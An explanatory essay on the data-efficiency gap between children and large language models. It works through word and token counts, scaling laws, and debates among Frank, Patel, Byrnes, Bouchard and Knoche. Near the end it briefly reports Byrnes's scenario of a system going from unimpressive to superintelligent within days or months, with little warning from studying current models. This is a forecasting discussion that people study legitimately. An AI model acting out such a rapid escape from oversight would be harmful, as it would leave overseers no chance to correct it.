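# The data-efficiency gap between human language learners and large language models

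## How much language a child and a model take in

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train one on trillions of words, whereas a child learns to speak from what people nearby say. The data-efficiency gap is the amount of language used to train a model divided by the amount a person has encountered by a given age. For the larger models of 2026 with published figures, the ratio is about 250,000 for a thirteen-year-old. It ranges from about 60,000 for a twenty-year-old who reads a lot to about four million for a five-year-old who hears little speech at home.

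### How a model trains on text

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In English, 100 tokens correspond to about 75 words.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. For example, after the words "The girl poured the milk into the", an untrained model gives "glass" about the same probability as "senate", while a trained one might give "glass" 40 per cent, "bowl" 20 per cent and "senate" almost none. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bigger is not always better* that developers can then adapt the model to particular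 tasks by training it further or by putting a few examples of a task in its prompt. A model's ability to learn a task from such examples, without further training, is called in-context learning.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 80 per cent, the loss is 0.22; at 40 per cent it is 0.92, and at 1 per cent it is 4.6.

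Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are the numbers inside it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which only 49 billion are used to process any one token. The K3 model that Kimi (2026) announced in July has 2.8 trillion. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each token. By that rule, pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10^25 operations. An epoch is one full pass through a training set, and an experiment on a few million words may run twenty epochs. Repeated passes add compute but no new text, so it matters whether a published total counts the text collected or the text processed.

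### What children hear

The best direct measurements come from recorders that children wear. Between 2006 and 2009, 329 English-speaking families around Denver put a small recorder in the front pocket of their child's clothes about once a month and left it running for the day. Software separated adult speech from other sound in 3,213 twelve-hour recordings and estimated the number of words. The children were aged from two months to four years. Adults spoke about 12,300 words near each child in twelve hours, or 4.5 million a year if those hours include nearly all of the day's talk. After the first few months of life, the amount barely changed with age.

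The count includes any clear adult speech within about three metres of the recorder, whether or not it was addressed to the child. It excludes television, speech from other children, and words that overlap with another voice.

The amount of speech children hear varies widely between families. The Denver families averaged 12,700 words a day, with a standard deviation of 4,300, and children whose mothers had finished college heard about 3,000 more words a day than the others. Children in the most talkative 2 per cent of families heard about 30 million more words over four years than those in the least talkative 2 per cent. In another project, with 321 recordings of children aged two to four, family figures ranged from 3,177 to 45,478 adult words a day.

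The Denver recordings stop at the fourth birthday, so any figure for a teenager is an extrapolation. Researchers often use one such figure, 100 million words by age 13, which comes from BabyLM, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) took a range of 2 to 7 million words a year from the Denver study, multiplied it by twelve years to get 24 to 84 million, and rounded up. The 100 million is therefore an upper limit for this population. At the average Denver rate, a thirteen-year-old would have heard about 58 million words.

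The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank instead estimated upper and lower bounds in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). The upper bound assumes that a child hears about a million words a month, which gives 60 million by age 5 and 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week, at 100,000 words each, adds roughly 10 million words a year, and ten to fifteen years of it bring a literate twenty-year-old's total to perhaps 400 million. The lower bound assumes that a child hears about 100,000 words a month and reads nothing, which gives 6 million words by age 5 and, with some rounding up, 30 million by age 20. Children who grow up with this little talk around them still learn to speak and can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

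A newer estimate lies between the bounds. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) pooled hand-made transcripts of 42 children and estimated that a child hears 1,537 words an hour. At twelve waking hours a day, this is 561,000 words a month, or about 88 million by age 13 if the rate holds. A child one standard deviation above the middle hears 1.71 times as much, and a child one below hears the middle amount divided by 1.71, so two fairly ordinary children can differ about threefold. The hourly rate is about 50% higher than Denver's, perhaps partly because some of the transcripts come from one-hour visits, typically in the early evening, when families talk more than usual.

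Estimates for adults rely more on assumptions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour and reaches 200 million by adulthood, which implies sixteen waking hours a day for seventeen years. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses an older estimate of 350 million words for the average college-age person. Patel's figure is within about a factor of two of Frank's upper bounds, and most of the difference depends on how much a person reads.

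### What models train on

DeepSeek trained the smaller of its two V4 models, Flash, on 32 trillion tokens and the larger, Pro, on 33 trillion. The corpus contains web pages, mathematics, code, long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports, and text in many languages.

The amount of text used to train language models has grown quickly. BERT, a widely used model from 2019, trained on a little over 3 billion words, which Warstadt and colleagues estimate is well beyond what a person encounters in a lifetime. Frank gives about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3 (2020) and about a trillion for Chinchilla (2022). Meta's Llama 3 used up to 15 trillion, according to Wilcox and colleagues, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion for a model with a trillion parameters.

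The largest published total here is 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, for Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. Alibaba released its successor, Qwen3.8, without a figure, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026). Several open models from the second half of 2026 trained on fewer tokens. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) trained on 12.5 trillion, and the two in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) trained on 10.5 trillion. Even the smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), with about a billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion.

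These are all open models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the number of tokens used to train their leading models, and Patel's "10s to 100s of trillions" for the frontier is an outsider's guess. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open releases against 24 disclosure requirements. The documentation gave the size of the training data for 37 releases, its breakdown by subject for three and its breakdown by language for two. Developers, including DeepSeek, often disclosed less about later releases than about earlier ones. There is no published figure for how much of the 33 trillion tokens is ordinary English prose.

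Token counts are also hard to compare, because each developer makes its own tokenizer. Motif 3's tokenizer packs several words into one token where it can, and the model's 12.5 trillion tokens would come to more than 15 trillion with other developers' tokenizers. In Frank's 2026 experiments, by contrast, 24 million words of transcribed family talk became about 47 million tokens, nearly two per word. The usual estimate of three quarters of a word per token is good enough for English text in bulk, but much less useful for code or many other languages.

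### Working out the ratio

At three quarters of a word per token, 33 trillion tokens are about 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times the estimate of 100 million. Dividing 25 trillion by the other estimates gives the following ratios.

| Person | Words met | Where the estimate comes from | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5, little talk at home | 6 million | Frank, lower bound | 4.2 million |
| Age 5, much talk at home | 60 million | Frank, upper bound | 420,000 |
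| Age 13, average Denver child | 58 million | Day-long recordings, extrapolated | 430,000 |
| Age 13, BabyLM convention | 100 million | Warstadt and colleagues | 250,000 |
| Age 20, little talk and no reading | 30 million | Frank, lower bound | 830,000 |
| Adult | 200 million | Patel, 2,000 words an hour | 125,000 |
| Age 20, steady reader | 400 million | Frank, upper bound with books | 63,000 |

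In 2023 Frank estimated the gap at three to five orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold to a hundred-thousandfold. Measured against his own bounds, it now runs from nearly five to more than six and a half orders of magnitude because training sets have grown.

Estimates of how much language a child takes in depend far more on age and household than on the unit of counting, but confusing words with tokens still causes errors. Patel starts from words per hour, calls the result 200 million tokens, and compares it with a frontier model's training tokens to get a gap "close to a million fold". Treating words as tokens inflates the ratio by a third. The choice of model matters more, since a millionfold gap would require a training set of 200 trillion tokens, six times what DeepSeek reports. With small models, the same mistake can change how an experiment is interpreted. *The Holistic Storage of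 Verb+Up Phrases* compares a model's 150 million tokens with a student's 350 million words and concludes that the model had a little less than half of what a student has had, but counted in words the share is closer to a third.

### What the two learners have learned

Children and models end up with different abilities, so the ratio of their inputs is not a fair measure of learning ability. The gap looks wider or narrower depending on which ability one compares.

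The data-efficiency gap looks narrowest for grammar. Wilcox and colleagues report that the best BabyLM entries, trained on 100 million words or fewer, came within a few percentage points of people at judging which sentences are grammatical. Getting close to human performance on this test therefore doesn't require trillions of words, or most of the 250,000-fold difference in input between models and children.

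Frank's 2026 study used parents' checklists to track the vocabularies of 1,841 children, and found that they needed to hear each new word fewer times than the last before learning it. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can learn "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Models that Frank trained on transcripts of adults talking with children did not become more efficient in this way. On this evidence, a single number for a child's data efficiency is misleading, because a child learns more efficiently at four than at two.

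A model does, however, end up with a great deal of knowledge about the world that no child has. Its training text covers dozens of languages or more, programming (17 per cent of Llama 3's corpus was code), and the specialist literature of many professions. DeepSeek's Pro and Flash models trained on nearly the same amount of text, but Pro has more than five times as many parameters. They scored 88.7 and 88.6 on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, Pro got 55.2 per cent and Flash 30.1. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it suggests that ordinary reading skill levels off early and that much of the rest of the training goes into learning facts.

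The human advantage seems greatest in learning new tasks. Frank wrote in 2023 that a language model trained on a human-sized amount of text could produce incoherent autocomplete at best, with no in-context learning, whereas a child at the lower bound of language input can handle unfamiliar games and devices. He cautioned that some of the apparent gap may come from differences in testing. Researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help but give models long reasoning problems, and most experiments with small children rely on objects and pictures that a text-only model cannot use.

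Without a breakdown of DeepSeek's corpus, nobody outside the company can properly subtract the other languages, code and specialist knowledge from the model's total. But even if only a tenth of the text were ordinary English of the sort a thirteen-year-old might meet, the ratio would still be 25,000, down from 250,000.

Developers choose how much text to train a model on by what will give them the best product for their money. The smallest K2-Horizon model has less than a thousandth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yet its developers trained it on 15 per cent as much text. The published totals therefore don't show how little text a model would need to match a child at any one thing.

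### The scaling law and data efficiency

To compare learners on equal terms one has to hold performance fixed and ask how much data each needs to get there. For language models researchers do this with a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text. They fit it to many training runs of different sizes and then extend it to larger ones. The best-known form comes from the 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind that introduced Chinchilla:

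L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text. It is above zero because language is not fully predictable. Even a perfect reader of English has to guess what comes after "They named the baby". A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on finite text. A, B, a and b are positive constants estimated by the fit. The two extra losses shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly.

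Because the terms are added, a larger model can make up for less text only up to a point, and vice versa. Raising N shrinks A/N^a but leaves B/D^b unchanged, so with a fixed amount of text, the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^b, however large the model.

Frank trained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on amounts of text at the scale of childhood, from half a million to 24 million words of archived family conversation. He measured the loss on about 600 words that small children tend to learn. Every copy had 124 million parameters, so the parameter term was constant and is included in E. The fit gave E of about 2.94, B of about 312 and b of about 0.32, with D counted in words. With these values, the loss falls from about 7.6 at half a million words to 4.3 at 24 million. Each doubling of the text cuts the part of the loss above E by a fifth, so halving that part takes nearly nine times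 as much text.

Data efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Many papers call it sample efficiency. To put a number on an improvement, researchers use an equivalent-data ratio: how many times more data a standard method would need to match the loss that a new method reaches on a fixed amount. Suppose that some new method, given the same 24 million words, reached a loss of 3.75 instead of 4.3. The standard amount D* that gives the same loss follows from setting E + B/D*^b equal to 3.75, which rearranges to

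D* = (B / (3.75 − E))^(1/b)

and comes to about 120 million words. The equivalent-data ratio is then 120 divided by 24, or 5. A drop of about an eighth in the loss thus counts as a fivefold gain in data efficiency, because b is small and the curve is nearly flat out there. For the same reason the ratio is sensitive to the fit, and here it relies on extending the curve to five times the largest amount of text that Frank used.

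The ratio also depends on the choice of standard method, and sometimes on the amount of data. If a new method lowers only the constant B, the ratio is the same at every scale. If it changes the exponent b, the ratio changes as the training set grows, so a fivefold gain at 24 million words may be much larger at 24 trillion, or may disappear.

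## The view that current learning methods lack something the brain has

Some researchers and commentators attribute the data-efficiency gap to the way models learn. They think a child's brain gets more out of each sentence than any current training method can, and that more text and larger models will not change this. They agree much less on other points, and their forecasts of when a machine will learn as well as a person differ widely.

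### Better data instead of better learning

Patel made this case in June 2026 in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He treats data efficiency as one definition of intelligence, and by that measure he doubts that models have improved much in recent years. He thinks the data has improved instead, because developers have gathered more of it, chosen it better and used large amounts of compute to produce it.

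Much of that compute goes into reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining. Patel describes it as a way of manufacturing data. The model tries a problem many times, an automatic checker picks out the attempts that worked, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those, much as pretraining makes it more likely to produce the next word of a web page.

This works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a million tries, the chance is 0.1 per cent, and the model almost never has a success to learn from. Developers therefore pay specialists to demonstrate the work. Patel cites job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply such data, for people to turn old documents into polished Word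 files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to draft market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and says the industry already earns billions of dollars a year.

Patel also cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. A competitor can in effect copy a rival's data by training on answers from the rival's model, but cannot copy its architecture or training tricks that way. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if the tricks drove most of the progress. This is weak evidence, because methods also spread through published papers and staff who change employers. Models could also have become more data-efficient while their data improved, and the essay does not measure data efficiency over time.

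### Learning one more skill

A common defence of language models is that pretraining does for a model what evolution did for people, so it is unfair to count all those trillions of tokens against it. Patel disputes this, arguing that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network. He adds that even if pretraining only brings a model to where an educated person already is, one can still compare how much more data each needs to learn a new skill.

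Patel argues that to learn another programming language, a pretrained model needs something like a hundred professors, whom an educated person would not need, and then a great deal of practice. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, whereas GRPO, a widely used training method, has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, compares the attempts, and adjusts the parameters to favour those that scored above average. Evolution cannot explain this difference, because the comparison begins after both learners have had their head start.

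Patel's numbers describe the resources companies use, which may be far more than the minimum needed. A developer wants a model that can format any document for any customer, and hundreds of specialists cover more kinds of work than one student would be asked to learn. The model also generates the thousands of attempts itself, so they use compute but no human-written text. A fairer test would train a pretrained model and an educated person in the same unfamiliar skill to the same standard, but Patel does not cite one.

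### Lessons in the prompt

The best reply to Patel is that a student's lesson should be compared with in-context learning rather than with training. In-context learning often lets a trained model do an unfamiliar task as soon as it is given a manual or a few worked examples, without demonstrations by hundreds of experts.

It is usually hard to tell whether a model learned from the prompt or already knew the answer from its training text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, avoided this problem by training models only on text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They showed these models a few Python functions and then gave them problems from the standard programming test HumanEval, which they also gave to models of identical design trained on the modern web. The pre-1931 models wrote some correct new programs, which they cannot have recalled from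 their training text. The scoring was generous, since a problem counted as solved if any one of 100 attempts was right.

Pretrained models can therefore learn some new things from very few examples, so Patel's argument is too strong if it is meant to cover all new learning. It is more convincing for skills that have to last. In-context learning doesn't change the parameters, so the model starts the next conversation without what it learned in this one. According to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, training currently stops permanently before a model goes into use. By contrast, a student who takes a programming course still knows the language a year later, and knows it much better after using it for that year.

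Developers can work around this by saving notes or instructions and loading them into later prompts, which preserves facts and procedures. It is much less clear that a model could keep improving at a trade for months by rereading its notes, because it would lose anything it did not write down, and much skill is hard to write down. To make an improvement permanent, developers go back to adjusting parameters, which requires the experts and repeated attempts that Patel describes.

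A network that adjusts its parameters after every lesson tends to lose what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they call catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with an algorithm they have developed. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. These are two founders' hopes for a new project, but they show that people who hold this view have specific ideas about what is missing.

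In-context learning also doesn't explain the original gap, because models acquire the ability to learn from a prompt during pretraining. Frank expected a model trained on a human-sized amount of text to have none of this ability, so anyone who cites it in answer to Patel still has to explain why it takes trillions of tokens to develop.

### Driving and robot arms

Patel's other examples involve physical skills. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the sixteen years the teenager has already spent learning how objects move, Patel puts the total at least three to four orders of magnitude below the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving models.

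Sixteen years at sixteen waking hours a day come to about 93,000 hours, so Patel's claim implies that the companies have used between 93 million and 930 million hours, or more. He does not say where the estimate comes from. Counting the teenager's earlier life shrinks the ratio by a factor of nearly 5,000, but if his estimate is right, a gap of a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold remains.

Patel also says that a person can learn within hours to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid by remote control. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations for robots, which he argues is still not enough for complex, open-ended tasks. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for fewer than 100,000 hours.

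Neither example provides much direct evidence about language. Evolution had far longer to prepare animals for seeing and moving than to prepare people for speech, so a person may start with a bigger advantage in learning to drive than in learning words. Still, the two examples make it harder to attribute the whole gap to the experience a person gathers before the first lesson.

### What might be missing

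Frank, a cognitive scientist who studies children, told *MIT Technology Review* in August 2026 that toddlers begin to speak in clear sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words. If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, he said, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". Wilkins (2026) repeats the remark from the magazine's article in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*.

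Estimates differ on how old children are when they have heard 30 million words. Frank said in an interview for Stanford Engineering that a 16-month-old has probably heard 15 million, which would put 30 million at a little over two and a half years. His more recent estimate of 561,000 words a month would put it at about four and a half. Most children can hold a conversation at either age. But GPT-2 is an early model, and its failure with standard training doesn't show that every other method would fail on the same text.

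Frank's finding that children get faster at learning words, while models trained on family talk do not, is better evidence, but it doesn't explain the difference. In 2023 Frank listed the concepts children already have, the sights and sounds that accompany the words they hear, and the social, interactive nature of their conversations as possible explanations for the gap. All of these could matter even if children and models learned by the same basic procedure, since a child might start with more and get better material. Frank's work is therefore strong evidence that the gap exists, but much weaker evidence that models lack a learning algorithm the brain has.

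Others attribute the gap to differences in how children and models learn. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, describes a framework that draws on linguistics, neuroscience, psychology and computational science. The framework proposes that children learn faster because of how they use information, not how much they receive. It synthesizes existing findings, so it gives researchers a proposal to test but does not test it. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum says that today's AI starts out very dumb and becomes very smart, whereas people are intelligent about simple things from the start and build on that. He notes that AI systems can beat human biologists at protein folding without knowing what a protein or a cell is.

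Pretraining uses one simple loss. The researcher Adam Marblestone, whom Patel interviewed and cites in his essay, thinks that evolution gave the brain a set of complex loss functions and a "steering subsystem" that guides its learning, according to the summary in Web Directions' *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Patel finds this plausible because loss functions could be compact enough to fit in the genome, while the detailed wiring of the brain would still have to come from experience. On this account, AI developers lack the right training objectives.

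### One gap, opposite forecasts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks the brain runs a different kind of learning algorithm from a language model's. In his view, the brain never stops learning, and it builds a model of the world that it uses to plan. Nor does it learn by pure imitation, the way a language model does in pretraining. He also sees little resemblance between the circuits of the cortex and the layers of a language model.

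Byrnes gives a version of the driving example that tries to keep experience equal. In it, a general-purpose learning program spends the equivalent of eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books, and then gets 30 hours of driving practice. Byrnes argues that no known program would then drive as well as a person, because if one existed, Waymo and Tesla would have used it and saved themselves a great deal of work. Byrnes also rejects the explanations that the method is known but too expensive, or that the resulting network would be too big for a car's computer. The argument relies on what companies have chosen not to do, which is suggestive but weaker evidence than an experiment.

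If a better algorithm exists, it may also need far less computing power to run. Byrnes guesses that a single consumer gaming chip could be enough for human-level intelligence at human speed, even counting the training. The guess is based mainly on estimates of how much computing the brain does, and less on data efficiency. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, revives an old scenario in which a small team with very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Studying today's models, which need large amounts of data, would then provide little warning of such a system.

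Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, takes the same gap as a reason to think that artificial general intelligence, a system that can think and learn as flexibly as a person, is a long way off. Bouchard puts the chance of it arriving before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. One of Bouchard's examples is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after, by Bouchard's count, 60,000 years of play against itself. Even a professional who had played for two-thirds of every day from birth to 35 would have had only about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar had more than 2,500 times as much.

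Bouchard doesn't think more data can make up for this gap in data efficiency. Many skills leave few records to train on. Psychotherapy sessions and important negotiations, for example, happen in private. Conditions also change, so a system that needs thousands of times more experience than a person will always be behind. Some leading StarCraft players suspected that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because its opponents played it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it.

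Byrnes has said that the two positions seem compatible, and they do agree on the central point that current methods lack something fundamental. A forecast also requires estimates of how long the missing idea will take to find, how much hardware it will need, and how far existing methods can go without it. The size of the gap helps little with these estimates. One discovery next year might close a 250,000-fold gap, or researchers might still be working on it in fifty years.

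Bouchard's confidence depended partly on the claim, made in late 2025, that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field. Bouchard took this as a sign that such models generalise very poorly. AI has since proved major new results in mathematics, so poor data efficiency evidently does not prevent a model from doing original work, at least in a field where a computer can check the answers.

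Patel was more open to this. He wrote in June that training a model may be absurdly wasteful, but that the developer can spread the cost over billions of uses. He said the leading companies plan to automate AI research with their current models and then have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. He left the question of whether that would work for later.

By November, Patel expected much faster progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

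Patel's new forecast is consistent with what he said about data efficiency in June. Mathematics suits the process his essay describes because a computer can check a proof and so turn compute into training data. Rapid progress in mathematics shows how far a data-hungry method can go when answers are easy to check, but it is little evidence about whether a model could learn a new trade from one course. The progress does make whatever current learning methods lack less of an obstacle to his forecast, since models that learn inefficiently may still be good enough researchers to find it.

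## The view that the comparison is unequal

Other researchers accept the numbers but think most comparisons between people and machines set a well-prepared learner against an unprepared one. Samuel Knoche argues this at length in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026). Byrnes and Bouchard draw opposite forecasts from the gap, but Knoche thinks both wrongly assume that current methods lack something fundamental. Knoche attributes most of the gap to what the learners already know, how big they are and which resources their developers were trying to save. Knoche thinks known techniques could close most of the rest, but they would use more compute.

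### What the learner already knows

Knoche's main argument is about priors, which are what a learner assumes before seeing any data. In Bayesian statistics, a learner gives each hypothesis a starting probability and revises it as evidence comes in. For two competing hypotheses the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. Suppose the first hypothesis is true and the ratio is 2 for every observation. A learner who starts with even odds passes 99 to 1 in favor of the truth after seven observations, while one who starts at a million to one against it needs 27. A bad starting guess on one question therefore adds only 20 observations, but learning to see or to speak means settling an enormous number of questions, and a learner with no useful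 assumptions needs extra observations for all of them.

A neural network that starts from random parameters is in roughly that position. Knoche describes a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons, by contrast, as a little further training after about two decades of pretraining. A new StarCraft player likewise already knows what an army and a map are. Knoche calculates that AlphaStar needed 18 years' worth of recorded human games and then about 13,300 years of play against itself, which is much less than Bouchard's estimate of 60,000 years but still far more than any person's practice.

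Knoche points out that pretrained models can also pick up new tasks quickly, through in-context learning. The same kind of network can therefore look very inefficient when trained from scratch and quite efficient after pretraining, so a figure for data efficiency means little without a description of the learner's prior. Research on image recognition gives this view some support. *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics* tracked people and neural networks as they learned to classify images, and found that the networks matched human data efficiency but generalised less well.

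The argument works less well for language. The 250,000-fold ratio covers the years in which a child is still acquiring the prior, so an existing prior cannot explain it. Something other than words has to make up the difference. Knoche suggests evolution and the senses, and he estimates that by age 12 a child's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much information as a leading model's training text. The argument also does not account for the example of the second programming language in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, because there the model has finished pretraining before the comparison begins.

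### A video game with the clues removed

Knoche's best evidence that priors matter comes from an experiment on people. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple browser platform game. The player moves a figure along platforms and up ladders, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Touching an angry pink creature, landing on spikes or falling off the bottom sends the player back to the start.

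The researchers recruited 120 people online for each version of the game and told them only to finish as fast as they could with the arrow keys. Nobody could play twice. The versions had the same layout and shortest route but differed in what players could recognise.

| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders work only with an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
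| Plain coloured blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background texture hides which surfaces can hold or lift the player | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the creature and ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background texture, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of the visual clues about objects removed together | 20 | 40 |

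Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to nearly three minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had about the same effect.

The players' routes show how they used the clues. In the original game nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 did. In the hardest version people moved around almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

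Dubey and colleagues tested whether the altered games were simply harder to look at for any learner. They used an artificial agent that earns a reward for reaching situations it cannot predict well, a rough equivalent of curiosity, and gave it a smaller game because the full one was too hard for any agent of the time. The agent did about as well with the meanings of objects hidden, with decoys added, or with usable surfaces disguised. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked similar, which nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers attributed this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image and so has a built-in bias toward visual similarity.

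People clearly owe much of their speed to prior knowledge, but it is harder to say how much of the gap this explains. In the smaller game with all its clues in place, people needed about 3,000 key inputs, which took just under a minute, while the agent needed about 4 million, more than a thousand times as many. Removing all the visual clues from the full game slowed people about elevenfold, to 20 minutes. At the same rate of input, that is about 60,000 inputs, still far fewer than the agent needed for the smaller game.

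Part of that remaining advantage must come from priors, because the players kept many of them. They still knew that things fall down, that the left arrow moves the figure left, that objects stay where they are and that games have goals. The researchers also made a version that added sideways gravity and scrambled keys to the other changes, but they didn't test it on the public. They found it extremely hard to finish themselves, even after hundreds of attempts at an earlier version. So the experiment can't separate the effect of the priors people kept from the effect of a better way of learning, and it doesn't show whether people learned their priors or were born with them.

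Strong assumptions can also be a handicap. In a simple game with a robot, a princess and several hidden rewards, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Plentiful text and scarce compute

Knoche next argues that training on the same page twice wastes money as long as a developer has more unread text than compute to process it. The second pass takes as much compute as training on a new page, and the new page will usually teach the model at least as much. Methods that do extra work on each page, such as having a model write variations on it, waste even more.

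Knoche says that training on the same text for up to four passes can lower the loss almost as much as using new text for each pass, yet developers have usually preferred new text. They also have a reason to make models smaller than would be best for learning from limited data, because a small model is cheaper to run for millions of users and they can make up for its size by training it on more text. The brain developed under the opposite constraint, with limited experience over a lifetime but room for many connections.

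These incentives help explain why published totals may be far above what a model needs, but they don't show how far. Four passes over the same data reduce the amount needed by a factor of about four, so other methods would have to supply nearly all of a 250,000-fold reduction. The argument is also weaker outside language. Driving data and robot demonstrations have always been expensive, so developers in those fields have had strong reason to look for data-efficient methods, yet their systems still use far more practice than a person does.

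### Learning inside a model of the world

Knoche concedes that the brain probably uses model-based reinforcement learning, while the reinforcement learning used on language models is mostly model-free. A model-free system learns only from real attempts. A model-based system also learns to predict what its actions will lead to, so it can try out actions in its own predictions, learn from the results, and need fewer real attempts.

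One of Knoche's examples is EfficientZero V2, a program that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested on old Atari video games. One part of its network compresses the screen into a short list of numbers, and another predicts how those numbers will change after a given action and what reward will follow. A third part suggests actions, and a fourth estimates how much reward is still to come.

Before each move in an Atari game, the program picks eight candidate actions and simulates 16 continuations, with more simulations for the actions that look best. It makes the move that does best in these simulations and trains itself to suggest such moves sooner. It also reviews old play using its latest predictions, so it can still learn from an early mistake much later.

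The standard test allows 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Wang and colleagues scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and it beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games.

The average overstates the program's performance, since Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix account for more than half of the total. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, the program scored about 100 against a person's 70,000. In Seaquest it scored about 2,000 against 42,000, and in Freeway it scored zero. Knoche notes that the program tends to win fast games that reward good moves right away, and to lose games that require long searches or a plan. He attributes this largely to priors, because someone who already knows what a key or a maze is for has a much better idea of where to look.

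For a narrow task with frequent feedback, then, a known method can learn from about as little play as a person would find reasonable. Extending this to everything a language model does is much harder. Knoche acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated a general model of the world good enough to train a language model inside. Such a model has been less necessary in mathematics and programming, because running a program or checking a proof often takes less computation than predicting the result.

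### Does imagined practice count?

In the discussion of the essay, Byrnes objected to counting only the two hours of real play. He drew a comparison to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games by playing, by his figure, 40 million games against itself. Even if 100 of those games had been enough to learn the rules and the program could have simulated the rest, Byrnes would still care about the 40 million, because the program needed that much practice.

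Byrnes also doubts that people get extra practice this way. Someone who plays chess in their head or goes over an embarrassing memory is paying little attention to what is around them, so the imagined experience replaces real experience instead of adding to it. He agrees that replay is useful to a developer with plenty of compute and little data, but thinks it is largely irrelevant when comparing machines with brains.

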